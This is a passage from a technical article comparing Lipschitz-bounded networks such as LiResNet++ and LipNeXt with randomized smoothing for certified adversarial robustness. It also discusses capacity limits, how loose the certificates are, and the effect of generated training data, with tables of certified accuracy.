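The ordinary classifier would presumably do better still if all its layers were retrained, so these gaps are on the small side.

Published certified accuracies are not always comparable. The 2024 paper lists the convolutional network SLL at 51.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255, while the LipNeXt paper lists it at 47.1%. In 2024, Hu and colleagues found an error in the public SLL code that left its layers without the intended Lipschitz bound. The lower figure may come from corrected code.

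### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier without bounding its layers. Its steps are:

1. Choose a noise level σ and make n copies of the image, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every colour value.
2. Run the classifier on all the copies and predict the most common answer.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower limit p on how often the classifier would give that answer over all possible noise. Most researchers accept a 0.1% chance that this limit is too high.
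4. If p is above ½, the prediction is safe up to a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The answer's share of the copies falls fastest if the classifier gives that answer on exactly one side of a flat boundary. In that case the share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches ½ at d = σΦ⁻¹(p). Φ⁻¹ of the share therefore changes by at most d/σ, which gives the smoothed classifier a Lipschitz bound even if the underlying network has none.

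The cost comes from the third step. Suppose all n copies get the same answer. If the true share were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ, so the lower limit at a 0.1% error rate is the p for which pⁿ = 0.001. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is:

| Runs per image | Lower limit p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

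Certifying a radius of 1 takes at least 301 runs at this noise level, and more if the network classifies some of the noisy copies differently. In the LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues put the usual number at thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, which is why most researchers test smoothing on at most 1,000 ImageNet images. LipNeXt takes one run per image, although a single run of a two-billion-parameter network requires a lot of computation.

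Hu and colleagues also argue that a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering it takes many more runs. The increase is manageable when the copies agree. In the example, a one-in-a-million error rate requires 601 runs instead of 301. The increase is larger when the answer's true share is only slightly above what the radius requires. A Lipschitz certificate has no such error rate, but rounding errors or coding mistakes can still make it wrong.

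On ImageNet, randomized smoothing is well ahead of Lipschitz-bounded models at radius 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified about 37% of test images in 2019, and Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified about 54% in 2022, while LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. The smoothing results come from 1,000 test images, so each could be off by about 3 points by chance, far less than these differences.

Carlini and colleagues denoise each noisy copy of the input with a diffusion model, then pass the result to an ordinary pre-trained classifier. Smoothing can therefore use the strongest uncertified models almost unchanged, whereas a Lipschitz network must be trained under its constraint from the start.

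The two approaches are closer on CIFAR-10. In 2024, Hu and colleagues compared LiResNet++ with smoothing methods published from 2019 to 2022. The table gives the share of images each method certifies.

| Radius | Smoothing, 2019 | Best smoothing result | LiResNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 69.5% |
| 0.5 | 43.0% | 65.5% | 52.2% |
| 0.75 | 32.0% | 51.9% | 41.7% |
| 1.0 | 22.0% | 39.8% | 35.1% |

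LiResNet++ beats the original method at every radius but trails the best smoothing methods by 5 to 13 points. LipNeXt also trails smoothing. Its largest CIFAR-10 model certifies 55.8% of images at radius 0.42, while smoothing certifies 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5.

### The gap in language

The language model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 has a loss of 5.047, compared with 3.280 for the ordinary baseline. The difference of 1.767 can be split into three parts using results from Newhouse and colleagues. The Modula baseline, which has no weight limits, has a loss of 3.491, so 0.211 of the difference does not come from the limits. The bounded design, with spectral normalisation at a limit of 8 per matrix, adds 0.091. Lowering the limit from 8 to 1 adds the other 1.465.

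Most of the difference therefore comes from lowering the limit from 8 to 1, which reduces the bound from 10¹³⁴ to 10. Newhouse and colleagues list no internet-text model with a limit in between. Models with limits of 2 and 4 would show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly. Even with a limit of 2, the layer-by-layer calculation used for the published models gives a bound of about 10⁸.

The baseline is far behind current models. It reproduces the performance of the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about 7,000 times as many parameters and trained on about 22,000 times as many tokens. Even a model that matched the baseline with a useful bound would not show whether the method works at Kimi K2's scale.

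### Can a bounded network represent an accurate model?

A small Lipschitz constant limits how quickly a function can change, but it does not by itself limit a classifier's clean accuracy. According to Furuya and colleagues, Béthune and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that dividing all of a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant K makes it 1-Lipschitz. The highest score stays the highest, so every prediction is the same.

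Rescaling a network to be 1-Lipschitz does not change its certificates, because the margins shrink by the same factor as K. The difficulty is then to get large margins, since a 1-Lipschitz network can be as accurate as an ordinary one but may have margins close to zero.

Large margins are also possible in principle, at least on the training images. Let D be the smallest distance between two training images of different classes, and give each class the score

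max(0, D/2 − distance to the nearest training image of that class).

This function is 1-Lipschitz and classifies every training image correctly with a margin of D/2, which certifies a radius of D / (2√2). A radius of 36/255 requires a D of only 0.4. Two 224 by 224 photographs that differ by one grey level in every colour value are already 1.5 apart, so it should be possible to certify the training images at this radius for nearly any collection without mislabelled duplicates.

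A similar argument works for text. Suppose no two word vectors are closer than 1.2 in RMS size, which is realistic because unrelated ones are about 1.41 apart. Any two different texts of the same length are then at least 1.2 apart in the max-RMS norm. Consider any language model whose scores have an RMS size of at most 8, the limit in the model with a bound of 10. A function that matches its scores at every real text and fades to zero within a distance of 0.6 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 8 / 0.6, or about 13, and gives the same predictions on every text.

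Rescaling also matters more for language models than for classifiers. Dividing the scores by K doesn't change which token is most likely, but it flattens the probabilities, which raises the loss.

These functions are enormous lookup tables, and the one for images would give no useful output far from its training images. They prove only that a small Lipschitz constant does not rule out a good fit. A practical network also has to be reasonably sized, learn from examples and handle new inputs.

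#### The approximation theorem

Furuya and colleagues come closer to real transformers. Their theorem covers functions that map a token x and a context, which is a cloud of other tokens, to one number. The function must be 1-Lipschitz in x and C-Lipschitz in the context, for a chosen constant C. On a bounded region, one of their transformers can approximate any such function to within any desired error at every input. The error does not depend on the length of the text, because a cloud can contain any number of tokens.

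Furuya and colleagues begin their proof by constructing, for any two inputs, a transformer that gives the desired value at both, provided the Lipschitz limits allow the difference between the two values. They then show that if two functions belong to the class, so do their maximum and minimum. To build the maximum, they run two transformers side by side inside a wider one, using two attention layers for each original pair. Taking maxima and minima of enough of the two-point transformers produces a function close to the target everywhere.

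The theorem proves that an accurate transformer with a small Lipschitz constant exists, but not that anyone could certify it layer by layer. The network begins with a linear map into a wider space and ends with a linear map to one number, and neither map's norm is limited. Furuya and colleagues then keep only the networks whose overall function obeys the Lipschitz limits. Such a network has a small true constant, but multiplying its layers' constants may give a large bound.

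The theorem also sets no upper limit on the network size required. It does not cover multi-class classifiers, which output a vector of scores, because vectors have no natural maximum or minimum. Furuya and colleagues add that the permitted step size in each attention layer depends on the region its inputs occupy, which is hard to estimate.

If limited expressive power matters in practice, bounded networks should struggle to fit even their training data. Hu and colleagues reported in 2024 that earlier LiResNets could not overfit the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and that adding more than about a dozen blocks hardly helped. This suggests that the networks underfit, although the cause could be their size, their loose Lipschitz bounds or the difficulty of optimising them.

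### Do robust models need more capacity?

Fitting a set of labels smoothly may take far more parameters than fitting them at all. Bubeck and Sellke proved a general version of this in 2021, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples with partly random labels, and each example has d numbers. Under conditions on the data and the model, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of the order of

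√(n · d / p).

A model can fit the labels of n training examples with about n parameters, but it needs about n · d parameters, where d is the input dimension, to do so with a small Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues cite Leino's (2023) result that certifying robustness tightly with a Lipschitz bound takes even more capacity.

For CIFAR-10, n · d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. For ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, it is about 190 billion, roughly 100 times the parameter count of the largest LipNeXt. These figures are only a rough guide, because the law leaves out constant factors and natural images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, which lowers the requirement. Still, they are consistent with LipNeXt's results, since it overfits CIFAR-10 at 256 million parameters but is still improving on ImageNet at two billion.

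More parameters alone seem unlikely to close the gap. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by 1.3 points. At that rate, matching the 37% that smoothing reached in 2019 would take about 11 more doublings, or more than four trillion parameters. That rate comes from a single pair of models, and gains from size usually shrink as models grow.

The kind of capacity also matters. In 2024, Hu and colleagues added parts to a LiResNet one after another and measured certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

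| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with 12 blocks | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| Eight extra dense layers | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| Orthogonal matrices in the layers before them | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| Orthogonal residual dense layers instead of ordinary ones | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| Better use of generated images | 78.1% | 50.1% |

A dense layer connects every input number to every output number. Eight dense layers gave the largest gain from added size, and sixteen gave only 0.3 to 0.4 points more.

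The researchers also tried a spatial MLP, a layer that resembles attention in that it mixes all positions of an image. It computes X + WX for each channel, where W is a learned matrix. Because W is fixed after training, the layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of I + W. Adding these layers changed certified accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.3 points. This is the closest available test of whether long-range mixing helps a bounded image model, and it showed almost no benefit. Attention might still help because its weights, unlike W, depend on the image.

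Testing the capacity explanation properly would require training bounded networks of many sizes on the same data and measuring their certified accuracy on training and test images. If capacity is the limit, both accuracies should rise with network size.

### How loose are the bounds?

A certificate can underestimate robustness for two reasons. The proven bound may exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant, as products of layer constants usually do. Even the true constant is the steepest slope anywhere, and the network may be much flatter around a particular image.

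Attacks give a limit on the combined effect. The table compares LiResNet++'s accuracy under AutoAttack with its certified accuracy, both from the 2024 paper. True robust accuracy must lie between the two.

| Dataset | 36/255: attacked | certified | 72/255: attacked | certified | 108/255: attacked | certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.3% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% | 53.5% |
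| CIFAR-100 | 55.5% | 50.1% | 48.7% | 38.5% | 42.2% | 29.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 42.9% | 37.0% | 38.1% | 26.8% | 33.7% | 18.6% |

Loose certificates can understate robust accuracy by at most 4 to 6 points at a radius of 36/255 and 13 to 16 points at 108/255. The gap widens because the certificate assumes that the margin shrinks at the maximum rate over the whole distance, so any overestimate of that rate causes a larger error at larger radii.

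Even a tight certificate would leave LiResNet++ with at most 42.9% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet at 36/255. Most of its shortfall is in clean accuracy, which a better certificate for the finished network cannot raise. A loose bound could still lower clean accuracy during training, because training penalises the network for its bound rather than its true slope. Hu and colleagues suspect that small overestimates multiply in deep networks, so training makes these networks smoother than necessary. This would explain why adding blocks stopped helping. When they compared seven ways to control the extra dense layers, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 75.4% and 78.1%, which suggests that looseness has a modest effect in that part of the network.

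For transformers, the overestimate may be much larger. Searching for the input where a model is steepest gives a lower limit on its true Lipschitz constant, which can be compared with the bound. Luo and colleagues describe a simple search for functions with one output. It starts from an input and repeatedly changes it to make the gradient longer. In the small classifiers of Tsuzuku and colleagues, the bound was 1.42 to about 40 times the steepest slope found, depending on how the classifiers were trained. Kim and colleagues searched only single attention heads.

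Nobody seems to have published a search for the steepest slope of a whole bounded transformer. The obvious model to test is the one with a bound of 10²⁶⁴, whose small activations suggest that the bound is far too high. If a thorough search found no slope above, say, 100, a better way of calculating bounds might certify an accurate language model. A slope of 10¹⁰ would rule that out, and the architecture or the training would have to change. Only a large result would be conclusive, because a search can miss the steepest input.

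Fazlyab and colleagues (2019) tighten Lipschitz bounds by analysing consecutive layers together, which can account for the layers stretching different directions. The computation this requires grows quickly with the size of the network, and Newhouse and colleagues leave the method to future work.

### Training data

Bounded image models benefit greatly from training on generated images. In 2024, Hu and colleagues trained LiResNet++ on different mixtures of real and generated images and measured certified accuracy at 36/255.

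| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |
| One real image for every three generated | 78.1% | 50.1% |

The best mixture adds 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 on CIFAR-100, more than any architecture change in the same paper. First discarding the 20% of generated images that the ordinary classifier scored as least like their intended class raised certified accuracy by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, where the generator more often produces images of the wrong class.

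More training data can also help more than a larger network. On Tiny ImageNet, LiResNet++ reaches 37.0% certified accuracy with 83 million parameters when trained with generated images, while LipNeXt reaches 35.0% with 256 million parameters and no generated images.

One of two competing explanations for why generated images help is that the real datasets are too small, so a large network learns margins around its training images that do not carry over to new ones. LipNeXt's robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 supports this explanation, since extra images reversed the decline.

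In 2024, Hu and colleagues gave a different explanation for why generated images help LiResNet++, arguing that they make up for a lack of capacity. In their view, a bounded network uses much of its limited capacity on difficult images, such as outliers and images close to the boundary between classes. Generated images are easier on average, so mixing them in leaves more capacity for learning a smooth boundary. As evidence, they report that the network fits generated images faster. They also cite Azizi and colleagues, who found that adding six times as many generated images as real ones lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks.

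Certified accuracy on the real training images would help to decide between these reasons. If it is high while test accuracy is low, the network lacks data. If both are low, the network cannot fit the data it has. Hu and colleagues report only test accuracy for LipNeXt on ImageNet, where the gap to ordinary models is large and data are plentiful. They also trained it there without generated images, so they did not directly test whether more data would help.

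Overfitting probably doesn't explain why the bounded language models fall short. Their training collection has about 10 billion tokens and they used at most 2.8 billion, so they need not have seen any text twice. The model with a bound of 10 is underfitting, but its training may also have been too short. Newhouse and colleagues gave extra tokens only to the model with a limit of 16. Training the model with a limit of 1 on the same 2.8 billion tokens would show how much of its loss is due to the shorter training.
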